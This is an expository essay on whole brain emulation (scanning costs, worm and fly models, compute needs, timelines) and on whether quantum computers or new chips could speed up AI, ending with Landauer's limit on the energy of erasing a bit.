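*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap drawn up after a workshop in Oxford. It distinguishes a simulation, which mimics only a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results.

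They give a formal version. Suppose a brain has a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that depends on its inputs I, and suppose a second rule g turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs stay within a set tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if its internal rule also matches the brain's, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

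No brain model could meet this definition for long. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial error grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation that meets this standard behaves in a way the original brain might have, but the original's actual behavior may still differ.

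*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define levels of success. The first are a complete scan and a parts list. The next is a model that shows basic brain activity such as sleeping and waking, then one with the full behaviour and learning ability of its species, then one with most of the memories and skills of a particular individual. A generic human emulation that could learn would be enough for AGI, but copying a trusted colleague would require the individual level.

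### From the 2008 roadmap to the 2025 report

The roadmap split the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and running that model on a computer. It rests on the hypothesis that people can emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks. They do need a database of its parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes.

That only works if details below some level don't matter. Someone can emulate an old computer from the bits in its memory, for example, without modelling the currents in its transistors. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "scale separation", and accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains had no such level.

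*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven candidate levels of detail for a model of the brain, from abstract modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Level 4 represents the firing of neurons and the way synapses, the connections between neurons, change with use. Level 5 adds voltages and ion channels, the pores that carry electrical current across a cell's surface, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell. The consensus was that scanning a brain for such a model would require a microscope that could resolve 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

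Zanichelli and colleagues divide the problem differently, into recording the activity of living brains, mapping their wiring after death, and building models from both. The roadmap expected builders to estimate each neuron's properties from the scan. Nobody can yet do that reliably, so recording becomes a major task of its own. Most of the figures in this table come from their report.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
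|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about 5,000 | complete, about ten times | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | no full count | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | about 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | over 50 million | complete | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 523 million in one cubic millimetre | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million |
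| Human | 86 billion | about 170 trillion | one cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | small areas, in patients |

### Mapping the wiring

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers traced the first worm map, published in 1986, by hand with coloured pens. It took them 15 years, and they had to combine slices from five animals.

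Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for that first map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, after adjusting for inflation. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. These figures could be too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. Mapping a human brain for $4 billion would require a cost of about 5 cents a neuron, a further 2,000-fold reduction, compared with the 165-fold reduction since 1986.

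Correcting the software's mistakes has historically taken the most labour. In a 2018 trial on the fly brain, reconstruction took 11 person-hours per neuron. The full map took about 33 person-years, or under half an hour per neuron. In the mapped cubic millimetre of human brain, people have fully corrected only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Better AI should help a great deal, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest methods have already cut the cost of correction to about that of taking the images.

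A memo posted to an online forum in 2026 estimates the cost of imaging a whole human brain. Its author wrote it with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. He says the ideas are his, but the appendices are less polished and mostly the model's work. The appendices contain much of the arithmetic, so the figures need checking.

The memo bases its estimate for a human brain on the mouse. One electron microscope capturing 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second would take about 80 years to image a mouse brain. The arithmetic is right, but the memo wrongly describes this scan as already done. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging it would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

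Expansion microscopy might be cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it 16 times or more in each direction, so that individual synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. The method can also show which proteins a synapse contains, which electron microscopes mostly cannot. At the speed of the best detailed demonstration so far, imaging a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. The memo's estimate of 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion assumes that someone combines the method with optics that are 56 times faster. Those optics exist, but so far only at a resolution too coarse for this work.

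### Recording a living brain

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another. To find out, researchers most often give neurons a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron is active. They can watch thousands of neurons at once under a microscope, but too slowly to see individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use as signals. In zebrafish larvae, the method is about a hundred times slower than the fastest neurons.

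Faster methods cover less of the brain. One group recorded voltage in 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons more than 200 times a second, but reported data from a single fish. Nobody has recorded every spike in 90 per cent of any animal's neurons, the share that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a "whole brain". They expect recording whole mammalian brains in such detail to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because light scatters in thick tissue and probes reach only the cells near them. Researchers can image a dead brain for as long as they need, so a complete human wiring map could exist long before a matching record of activity.

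They therefore want researchers to learn how structure determines activity in small animals, where both can be measured, and then apply the findings to mammals. Studies of the worm show why this is hard. One group stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they are not directly connected to. Between 40 and 50 per cent of synaptic connections can also differ between worms of the same age and sex.

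### What the worm and fly models can do

Researchers have had a complete wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system for 40 years but still have not fully emulated the animal. The best integrated model, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. It steers a simulated body with 96 muscles along a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts worms, but it does little else and cannot learn.

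Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks could predict about the next 14 seconds of a worm's neural activity. If the group's scaling trend holds, predicting two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

A fruit fly model from 2024 did better, with few assumptions. It included over 127,000 neurons and their connections from the wiring map, and used the same simple firing rule for every neuron. Its only fitted number was the strength of a synapse, chosen so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would activate a feeding neuron by about the right amount. The model was then right on 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions, most of them about feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring alone determines some simple responses. But the model's neurons do not fire unless something stimulates them,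 and it leaves out learning, hunger and most of the brain's chemical signals.

The best-known result of 2026 adds a body to this model. In March, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company described it as a complete emulation. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly.

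Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals from the virtual body's senses to the brain model and reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then turn those commands into leg movements. The team set the links between senses, neurons and movements partly by hand. Visual signals reach the brain model but barely affect what the virtual fly does.

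Within two weeks, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues replied by attaching a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and training the combination to walk, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. A brain model that doesn't resemble a fly's brain can therefore make a fly body walk, as long as trained software connects the two. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, agreed that the virtual fly is not a full copy of a fly. The 164 predictions are much better evidence for the underlying brain model than the video is, because researchers checked them against real animals.

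Other work this year shows that neither mapping the wiring nor running the computation is now the main obstacle to emulating a fly's brain. In June, *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the map traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. In October, *FPGAFly* (2026) described running a network of 166,700 fly neurons on a single reprogrammable chip.

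### The missing rules of learning

Zanichelli and colleagues consider lack of data a more fundamental limit on today's models than computing power. Researchers rarely have wiring and activity data from the same animal, and even when they do, many different model settings can fit the same recording. To tell these settings apart, experimenters have to switch neurons on and off and watch what changes.

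According to the memo, the critical gap is a narrower one: nobody knows the rules governing slow changes in synapses well enough to predict how those changes will unfold in a working brain. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days and weeks. These changes underlie learning and memory. Neurons' responses to signals, which take milliseconds, are better understood, and biologists have known the equations for them for decades.

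The rules for how synapses change are hard to work out because microscopes that can resolve every synapse need dead tissue. They capture a synapse at a single moment, so researchers cannot use them to follow it through a day of learning. Researchers can watch neurons in a dish for longer, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

A model without these rules could react but not form memories. The memo's author thinks it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Slightly wrong rules could be worse, since they would keep changing the emulation in the wrong direction. He points out that antidepressants, sedatives, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all noticeably affect learning or personality, although they act on molecules and leave most of the wiring unchanged. By contrast, people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak.

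This evidence shows that the rules are sensitive to chemistry, but not how accurate they have to be. People taking sedatives remain recognisable and can do many jobs. An emulation with similar errors might still be a capable worker even if it failed as a copy of one person.

The cost of learning the rules depends on the number of measurements needed. For each one, a researcher would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it, wait, and destroy it to read its chemical state. Each measurement would cost $30 to $100 at scale, by the memo's estimate. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which is more than the scan would cost. The author doesn't know which number of measurements is closer to what is needed.

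### How many chips one brain would need

The memo also estimates the computing power required, using a model that updates everything 10,000 times a second. Each synapse needs about 80,000 operations a second, and the 170 trillion synapses account for 98 per cent of the total of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do 67 × 10¹² operations a second of the kind a brain model needs. The chip's much faster circuits for multiplying matrices don't help with such irregular work.

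1.4 × 10¹⁹ / 67 × 10¹² ≈ 209,000 chips

Most of those operations are unnecessary because neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire only one to five times a second on average. Over 99.9 per cent of synapse updates therefore have no new signal to process. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could reduce the total work by a factor of 10 to 50. Combining that saving with less precise numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, and adding an allowance for learning brings the number of chips needed for the arithmetic to about 10,000. The appendix gives half that number, apparently because it includes the saving from lower precision twice.

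Memory then becomes the bottleneck, because a chip has to store the state of every synapse whether or not it is active. The memo says that one emulation must hold 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and therefore needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. These figures don't fit together:

| Chips | Memory they hold |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 petabytes |
| 20,000 (the memo's central estimate) | 1.6 petabytes |
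| 37,500 | 3 petabytes |
| 62,500 | 5 petabytes |

The lower chip counts depend on an assumption in the appendix that a builder can delete the weakest synapses, perhaps half to nine-tenths of them. According to the appendix, nobody has validated this in a realistic brain model. If no synapses are deleted, the memo's memory requirement works out to roughly 40,000 to 60,000 chips.

Newer chips have more memory, however. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 10,000 to 17,000 of them could hold 3 to 5 petabytes. They find that memory is also the bottleneck for simulating a mouse brain, because a single Blackwell Ultra could run the calculations fast enough but could not store the simulation.

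Running 20,000 H100s, the memo's central estimate, would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 an hour per chip. The author thinks an emulation could run at up to five times human speed, because at higher speeds the chips could not finish each step and exchange signals in time. That seems optimistic, since in a 2024 test 14,000 graphics chips ran 86 billion simplified neurons at about 1/120 of real time, 600 times slower than he proposes. Even at five times human speed, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a well-paid human expert.

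At these prices, the first emulations would add little to AI research. By the memo's estimate, the same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and one per cent of the AI computing power it projects for the end of 2027 would support about 50 emulated people. But the comparison matters only if AI models can do the same work. If emulation somehow came before such models, even a few dozen tireless researchers might be worth the money, and engineers would have a strong reason to make them cheaper.

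### Dates for a human emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, forecast when emulation might arrive by randomly generating thousands of possible futures, each combining assumptions about computing needs, funding, scanning technology and progress in neuroscience. He found a significant chance that emulation arrives before 2064, if it is feasible at all. It tended to arrive early in futures where a coarse model was good enough, while computing power was more often a problem in futures where it arrived later.

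The memo gives no year for a human emulation. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and thinks it very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain by then. He assumes funding stays near its present level, which he puts in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The memo's author accepts that investment on the scale of AI's hundreds of billions of dollars would bring the date forward.

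Eon is far more optimistic, at least about mice. According to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, the company wants to build a full emulation of a mouse brain within two years. Imaging one mouse brain in that time would take about 40 electron microscopes running continuously, producing about a million terabytes of data. The imaging is possible with enough money, but the team would also have to trace 70 million neurons and find the rules of learning in the same two years.

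Sandberg's range allows for an emulation before 2050, the median expert's date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. But if AGI comes in 2032, as Metaculus forecasters suggested in July, then for emulation to come first, researchers would have to go from emulating part of a worm to emulating a whole human in six years.

### What superintelligent AI could not hurry

AI could also do the research. The memo estimates that even superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) would need about a year or more to produce a human emulation. It predicts that such AI would trace neurons at almost no cost and design better experiments, but that several physical steps would still take time.

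| Step | What limits it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Growing neurons to learn the rules of change | cells must mature | 1 to 3 months a batch |
| Trial scans and emulations of mice | each trial informs the next | at least several months |
| Preserving, swelling and staining the human brain | chemical reactions | at least several weeks |
| Imaging it | number of microscopes | 1 year with 16,000 |

The steps come mostly in sequence. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team cannot go back for an important protein it failed to record. The team therefore has to learn the rules and test them on mice first, so that it knows what to record. The author's very optimistic estimate for the total time is six months, with about $10 billion spent on equipment, but he considers more than a year realistic.

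Even a year seems fast based on his own figures. With 16,000 microscopes, imaging alone takes a year, so the whole sequence takes about a year and a half. Finishing in six months would leave less than three months for imaging, which would require over 64,000 microscopes. At the current price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $11 billion to $16 billion, more than the whole equipment budget. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable instruments a year, so factories would have to expand enormously during the earlier steps. The faster optics would also have to work at the finer resolution.

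The appendix on laboratory work also contains two large errors. It gives 6.5 hours as the time needed to image each cubic millimetre of brain, but 16,000 microscopes working for a year implies about five days, so the appendix makes the processing of each block look too quick. It also says that a one-millimetre cube, swollen to 16 times its width, measures 16 centimetres on a side rather than 1.6, which makes the laboratory look far too large. Neither error changes the estimate of 16,000 microscopes.

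Testing whether an emulation learns properly could add more time. Observing a mouse learn something over three months takes three months, however fast the computer is. The author mentions that long-term behaviour is hard to validate but does not estimate how much time this would add. If the builders insisted on checking months of learning in mice and then in monkeys, as he suggests they might, the project could easily take two years or more.

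The estimate could also be too high if superintelligent AI found a better way to scan. The author doubts this, arguing that a brain contains petabytes of information spread through 1.2 litres of tissue, and that no known signal could carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. His argument is reasonable for known methods, but it doesn't rule out every possible machine. Sandberg and Bostrom, for instance, expected molecular nanotechnology to speed up brain emulation.

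If emulation arrived even one or two years after AGI, the first AGI would not be an emulation. The author therefore sees little safety benefit in funding emulation research now, unless governments agree to halt further AI development long enough to finish that research.

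## Quantum computers: whether a faster algorithm would help AI at all

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are physical systems, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, that can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Physicists have built machines with a hundred or more qubits, so the technology, unlike brain emulation or molecular manufacturing, already works on a small scale. Its value to AI is much less certain. A large, reliable quantum computer would speed up AI only if it could train or run AI systems faster than ordinary chips do, or if it helped someone make better chips.

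A set of n qubits has 2ⁿ weights, one for each string of n zeros and ones. This is the basis for the claim in Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) that 300 qubits could in theory store more information than the number of particles in the known universe. But measuring 300 qubits gives only 300 ordinary bits and destroys the rest of the information. A quantum algorithm has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do that only for certain problems.

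For a few problems, the speedup is exponential. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would factor large numbers in vastly fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer, which would break the widely used RSA encryption. Quantum computers would have a similar advantage in simulating molecules and materials. For a much wider range of tasks, including search, optimisation and parts of machine learning, the speedup is usually quadratic, so a job that takes N steps on an ordinary computer takes about √N on a quantum one. For example, a trillion steps would become about a million.

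### The break-even calculation

Those million steps are much slower, mainly because of errors. A physical qubit fails roughly once in a thousand operations, so engineers spread each unit of information over many physical qubits, called a logical qubit, and check them constantly. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of an American workshop, quantum operations are unlikely to become faster than ordinary ones, so any advantage has to come from using fewer operations.

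A group at Google calculated how large a problem must be before the saving in steps makes up for the slower machine. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimate that one basic logical operation on an error-corrected superconducting machine takes 170 microseconds. They assume that a useful step needs at least 100 of these, or 17 milliseconds. An ordinary processor could do the same step in about 33 nanoseconds. If t_Q is the time for a quantum step and t_C the time for an ordinary one, the two machines finish together when

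N × t_C = √N × t_Q

which gives √N = t_Q / t_C, and a running time of t_Q² / t_C. With these step times, √N is about 515,000, so N is about 270 billion and both machines take 2.4 hours. The ordinary processor wins on anything smaller. On a problem 100 times larger, the quantum computer finishes in one day and the processor in ten.

Most problems with a quadratic speedup are easy to divide among many classical processors, and the break-even time grows in proportion to the number of processors. It would be encouraging against a single processor, but against 3,000 it is about ten months. Dividing the work among quantum computers helps less. If k of them each search 1/k of the N possibilities, each needs √(N/k) steps, so a hundred machines are only ten times faster than one.

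Babbush and colleagues repeated the calculation for larger speedups, which reduce N steps to the cube root or fourth root of N. The columns show how many times faster the ordinary computer runs when it uses many processors.

| Quantum speedup | Break-even against one processor | Against a 1,000-fold faster cluster | Against a million-fold faster cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 280 years |
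| Cubic | 12 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Quartic | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

AI companies train models on tens of thousands of chips, each doing the work of many ordinary processors, so the last column is closest to their situation. A quartic speedup would be very useful there, but the few examples Babbush and colleagues list do not include training neural networks.

The quadratic row also favors the quantum computer because it assumes steps of only 100 operations, and most interesting steps need more. For simulated annealing, a real method that looks for good solutions by making random changes, the break-even time is 320 days against one processor and 880,000 years against the million-fold faster cluster.

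*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) makes a comparison closer to AI, between an imagined quantum computer and a chip like Nvidia's A100, from 2020. The quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per operation, which is much better than any existing machine. A circuit for multiplying 16-bit numbers would use about 470 qubits, so 21 circuits would fit. Each multiplication would take 2 milliseconds, so the machine would do about 10,500 a second, while the A100 does 195 trillion. With a quadratic speedup and only one multiplication per step, the quantum computer would need to run for about 20 days to catch up with one A100. Nvidia's more recent B200 is about seven times as fast as the A100.

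These break-even times depend heavily on how much error correction slows each quantum step. A faster step reduces both the number of steps needed to break even and the time each one takes, so a tenfold speedup cuts the break-even time a hundredfold. Against the 1,000-fold cluster, a tenfold speedup would cut 100 days to one day, and a hundredfold speedup would cut it to 15 minutes. For simulated annealing, the same speedups would still leave break-even times of 8.8 years and 32 days. Slower hardware lengthens the break-even time in the same way. Babbush and colleagues expect machines that use trapped ions, which are electrically charged atoms, to run about 100 times slower than superconducting ones. At that speed, the break-even time against a single processor would rise from 2.4 hours to almost three years.

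### Getting the data in

Even a very large speedup is useless if the computer spends all its time reading data. Hoefler and colleagues assume one operation per bit of input, so 10,000 qubits working in steps of 10 microseconds can read 1 gigabit a second, whereas the A100 GPU reads its memory at 10,000 gigabits a second.

A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at 16 bits each, holds 1,600 gigabits. Reading all of them takes 0.16 seconds at the A100's rate and 27 minutes at the quantum computer's rate. An ordinary language model has to read its parameters again for roughly every word it writes.

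Searching stored data has the same problem. A quantum computer can search a list of N entries in √N steps, but each step must involve every entry. If it has to load the entries one at a time, the search takes N × √N operations, which is worse than reading the list once. In principle, a quantum memory could make all the entries available together. But *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) points out that maintaining one would take so much ordinary computing that the supporting computers could often solve the problem themselves.

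Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will suit problems with little data and a lot of computation. Training a large AI model takes a lot of both. They list many current machine-learning training methods among the unlikely uses.

### How an ordinary algorithm caught up

An exponential speedup would make up for the slow steps, and machine learning once seemed to offer several such speedups. A well-known example was for recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like from a huge table of customers and products. Such tables are often close to "low-rank", meaning a few underlying tastes explain most of the ratings. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash described a quantum algorithm for this task whose running time grew only with the logarithm of the table's size, exponentially better than any ordinary method then known.

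In *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018), Ewin Tang nearly matched a quantum recommendation algorithm with an ordinary one. The quantum algorithm relied on a data structure that prepared the table of user preferences in advance. Tang noticed that a similar structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with large entries more likely to come up. For a low-rank table, a modest sample chosen this way is enough to make a good recommendation. Most of the apparent quantum advantage had come from comparing a quantum algorithm that had specially prepared data with ordinary algorithms that did not.

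Tang's result did not make the two algorithms equally fast. Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues (2019) tested such methods in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* and found that they performed better than the theory guaranteed. But the methods worked well only on very large tables that were low-rank and numerically well behaved, and real data often isn't low-rank. Quantum computers could therefore still have an advantage on other kinds of data, but anyone claiming one has to show that no ordinary algorithm can match it.

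### A proven advantage in memory

Zhao and colleagues at Caltech, MIT, Google and the company Oratomic have proved such a claim. In their method, a quantum computer reads examples one at a time, uses each to adjust its qubits slightly, and discards it, so it needs neither a quantum memory nor a stored copy of the data. They show that it could learn to sort items into two classes using a number of qubits that grows only with a power of the logarithm of D, the number of features describing each item. An ordinary computer with much less memory than D could not do this, even with unlimited time.

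The quantum computer's advantage is that it needs less memory. An ordinary computer with enough memory can do the same job, and the proof gives no reason to think that a quantum computer would do it faster. The quantum computer still has to read roughly as many examples as there are items in the dataset. It saves time only when the data keep changing and the ordinary computer has too little memory.

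The proof also requires each example to have few non-zero features and the data to be numerically well behaved. It covers linear classifiers, which draw a flat boundary between two classes, and principal component analysis, a standard method of summarising data. Modern language models are far more complicated than either.

In simulations on film reviews and on gene activity in single cells, the method used fewer than 60 logical qubits and reduced the size of the machine by a factor of 10,000 to 1 million. Even a millionfold saving with 60 qubits replaces only 60 million stored numbers, or about 240 megabytes, which a phone can hold easily. The advantage would matter in practice only for datasets with too many features to fit in ordinary memory. A company training AI on text would also need a version of the theorem for neural networks, which nobody has.

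### Better materials for chips

Quantum computers could more plausibly help AI by simulating materials. The input is small (the positions and types of some atoms) and the speedup is exponential, which is why Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising uses.

Estimates of the hardware such simulations need have fallen. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many physical qubits it would take to find the lowest energy of the Fermi–Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons moving through a solid. A 16-by-16 grid, which is too hard for ordinary computers, would need 58,000, compared with 940,000 in the best earlier estimate. Each run would take one to four minutes on fast hardware. The researchers work for Iceberg Quantum, a company in Sydney, and nobody has built their design.

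Even if a simulation identified a better material, chipmakers would still have to produce it reliably at enormous scale and make it work with everything else on the chip. Intel, for example, began selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator in 2007, after about a decade of industry research. If a quantum simulation did lead to chips twice as good as they would otherwise have been, the gain would equal less than four months of progress at a growth rate of tenfold a year. Accurate simulation might matter more for molecular nanotechnology, where designers lack reliable calculations of how molecules react.

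### Forecasting the hardware

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, tried to predict when large machines would arrive by extrapolating past progress. They collected data on 52 quantum computers from 2003 to 2020, and recorded the number of physical qubits and the error rate of operations on pairs of qubits. They then combined these into one measure, the number of logical qubits that a machine could support:

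logical qubits = physical qubits / [4 × log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(10⁻² / p) + 1]²

Here p is the physical error rate, 10⁻² is the rate above which error correction stops working, and 10⁻¹⁸ is the error rate required of a logical qubit. At a physical error rate of one in a thousand, the term in brackets equals 63, so one logical qubit takes 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits. At one in ten thousand, it takes 900.

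One analysis, limited to superconducting machines, extended the trends in record qubit counts and record error rates separately. It repeated this on 1,000 random resamplings of the data to see how much the answer varied. The samples typically contained only 11 record qubit counts and six record error rates.

| Milestone | Threshold | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept for error correction | 1 logical qubit | early 2030 | early 2026 to early 2033 |
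| Breaking RSA-2048 encryption | 4,100 logical qubits | early 2050 | mid-2039 to mid-2058 |

Sevilla and Riedel considered these dates optimistic, because the model used only records and assumed that exponential progress would continue. Experts in a 2019 survey were even more optimistic. Half thought a quantum computer was likely or highly likely to break RSA-2048 by 2035.

Quantum computers have already passed the first milestone, if its words are read in their ordinary sense. Google's superconducting chip Willow showed in 2024 that adding physical qubits to a logical qubit could reduce its errors, and Harvard Gazette reported in November 2025 that a team using 448 atoms had combined all the essential elements of scalable error correction. In July, IBM (2026) announced a calculation with 70 logical qubits and 2,415 logical two-qubit operations. It took 15 minutes, and the company says ordinary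 computers could not practically do it, though the task was a test of the machine and had no direct use.

The best error rate, from October, is about five errors per million rounds of checking, which Quantinuum (2026) reported for a logical qubit in Helios, its 98-qubit trapped-ion machine. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives 772 per million for Willow. Both figures are for storing information, which is easier than computing with it. For a simple operation between two logical qubits, The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports about one error in 14,000 uses. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) puts the threshold for broad practical usefulness at a billion to a trillion operations.

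By the formula, however, even the first milestone is still some way off. At a physical error rate of one in a thousand, the 448-atom machine would count as about 0.11 logical qubits and Helios as about 0.02. The formula requires such a low logical error rate that a working demonstration counts for little. The forecast can therefore look too slow if the assessor uses the milestone's wording, or still on course if they use the formula.

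### When the target moves

The RSA forecast has a different weakness. Its threshold of 4,100 logical qubits was based on the algorithms of the time. At an error rate of one in a thousand, that threshold corresponds to about 16 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) gives a similar estimate of 20 million.

Six years later, Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025) reduced this to under a million while assuming the same hardware. A new method of approximate arithmetic cut the number of logical qubits to about 1,400. Most of these are idle at any moment, and a denser code stores each idle one in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. He also found a more compact way to prepare the special states that the calculation consumes. In exchange, the calculation takes just under five days instead of eight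 hours.

Gidney saw no way to make another tenfold cut in the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 without changing the assumptions about hardware. Nine months later, Webster and colleagues made such a cut by assuming that qubits can interact with others beyond their nearest neighbours. They calculate that fewer than 100,000 qubits could then break RSA-2048 in about a month.

The forecast can change a lot even if the hardware trend stays the same. In Sevilla and Riedel's forecast, machines improve by a factor of 4,100 between the two median dates, early 2030 and early 2050, or about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. The table applies that rate to the newer requirements, with the physical error rate fixed at one in a thousand.

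| Requirement for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Median date on the same hardware trend |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 16 million | 2050 |
| Gidney | 900,000 | about 2043 |
| Webster and colleagues | 100,000 | about 2038 |

From 2019 to 2025, better algorithms reduced the number of qubits needed by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, slightly faster than the rate of hardware improvement in the forecast. If both trends continue, extrapolating only the hardware could therefore make the wait seem about twice as long as it will be.

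Qubit counts can also exaggerate progress, because designers can use fewer qubits by letting the computation run longer. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives the lowest count so far, but machines that use atoms are slow. The design by Webster and colleagues needs 2.7 million to 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month on hardware whose error-checking cycle takes a millisecond rather than a microsecond. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that working out which errors have occurred can take 30 to 100 milliseconds with the newer error-correcting codes.

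Uncertainty about dates doesn't have to delay a decision. Gidney agrees with a draft American plan to phase out vulnerable encryption after 2030 and ban it after 2035. He doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he doesn't want security to depend on slow progress.

No known quantum algorithm trains large language models faster than ordinary chips, so AI companies cannot estimate how many qubits they would need or when a machine will have them. Researchers can make both estimates for codebreaking, because a quantum algorithm for it has existed since 1994. Quantinuum plans to have a fully error-corrected computer available by 2029, before many forecasts of AGI, but meeting that date would not by itself make AI training faster.

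## New kinds of chips: from physical limits to months gained

Quantum computers would need new algorithms before they could speed up AI training. Most other proposed chips would do arithmetic that AI systems already use, but with less electricity. Their developers claim savings from tenfold to ten-thousandfold. To judge how much such a saving would matter, an assessor has to compare it with what physics allows and with how efficient ordinary chips will be by the time the new one is on sale.

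### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. A memory cell that holds one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit puts the cell into the same state whatever it held before, which halves the number of possibilities and lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of disorder, by k_B × ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, in the form of heat:

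E = k_B × T × ln 2

At 300 K (27 °C), the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Cooling the chip lowers this minimum, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

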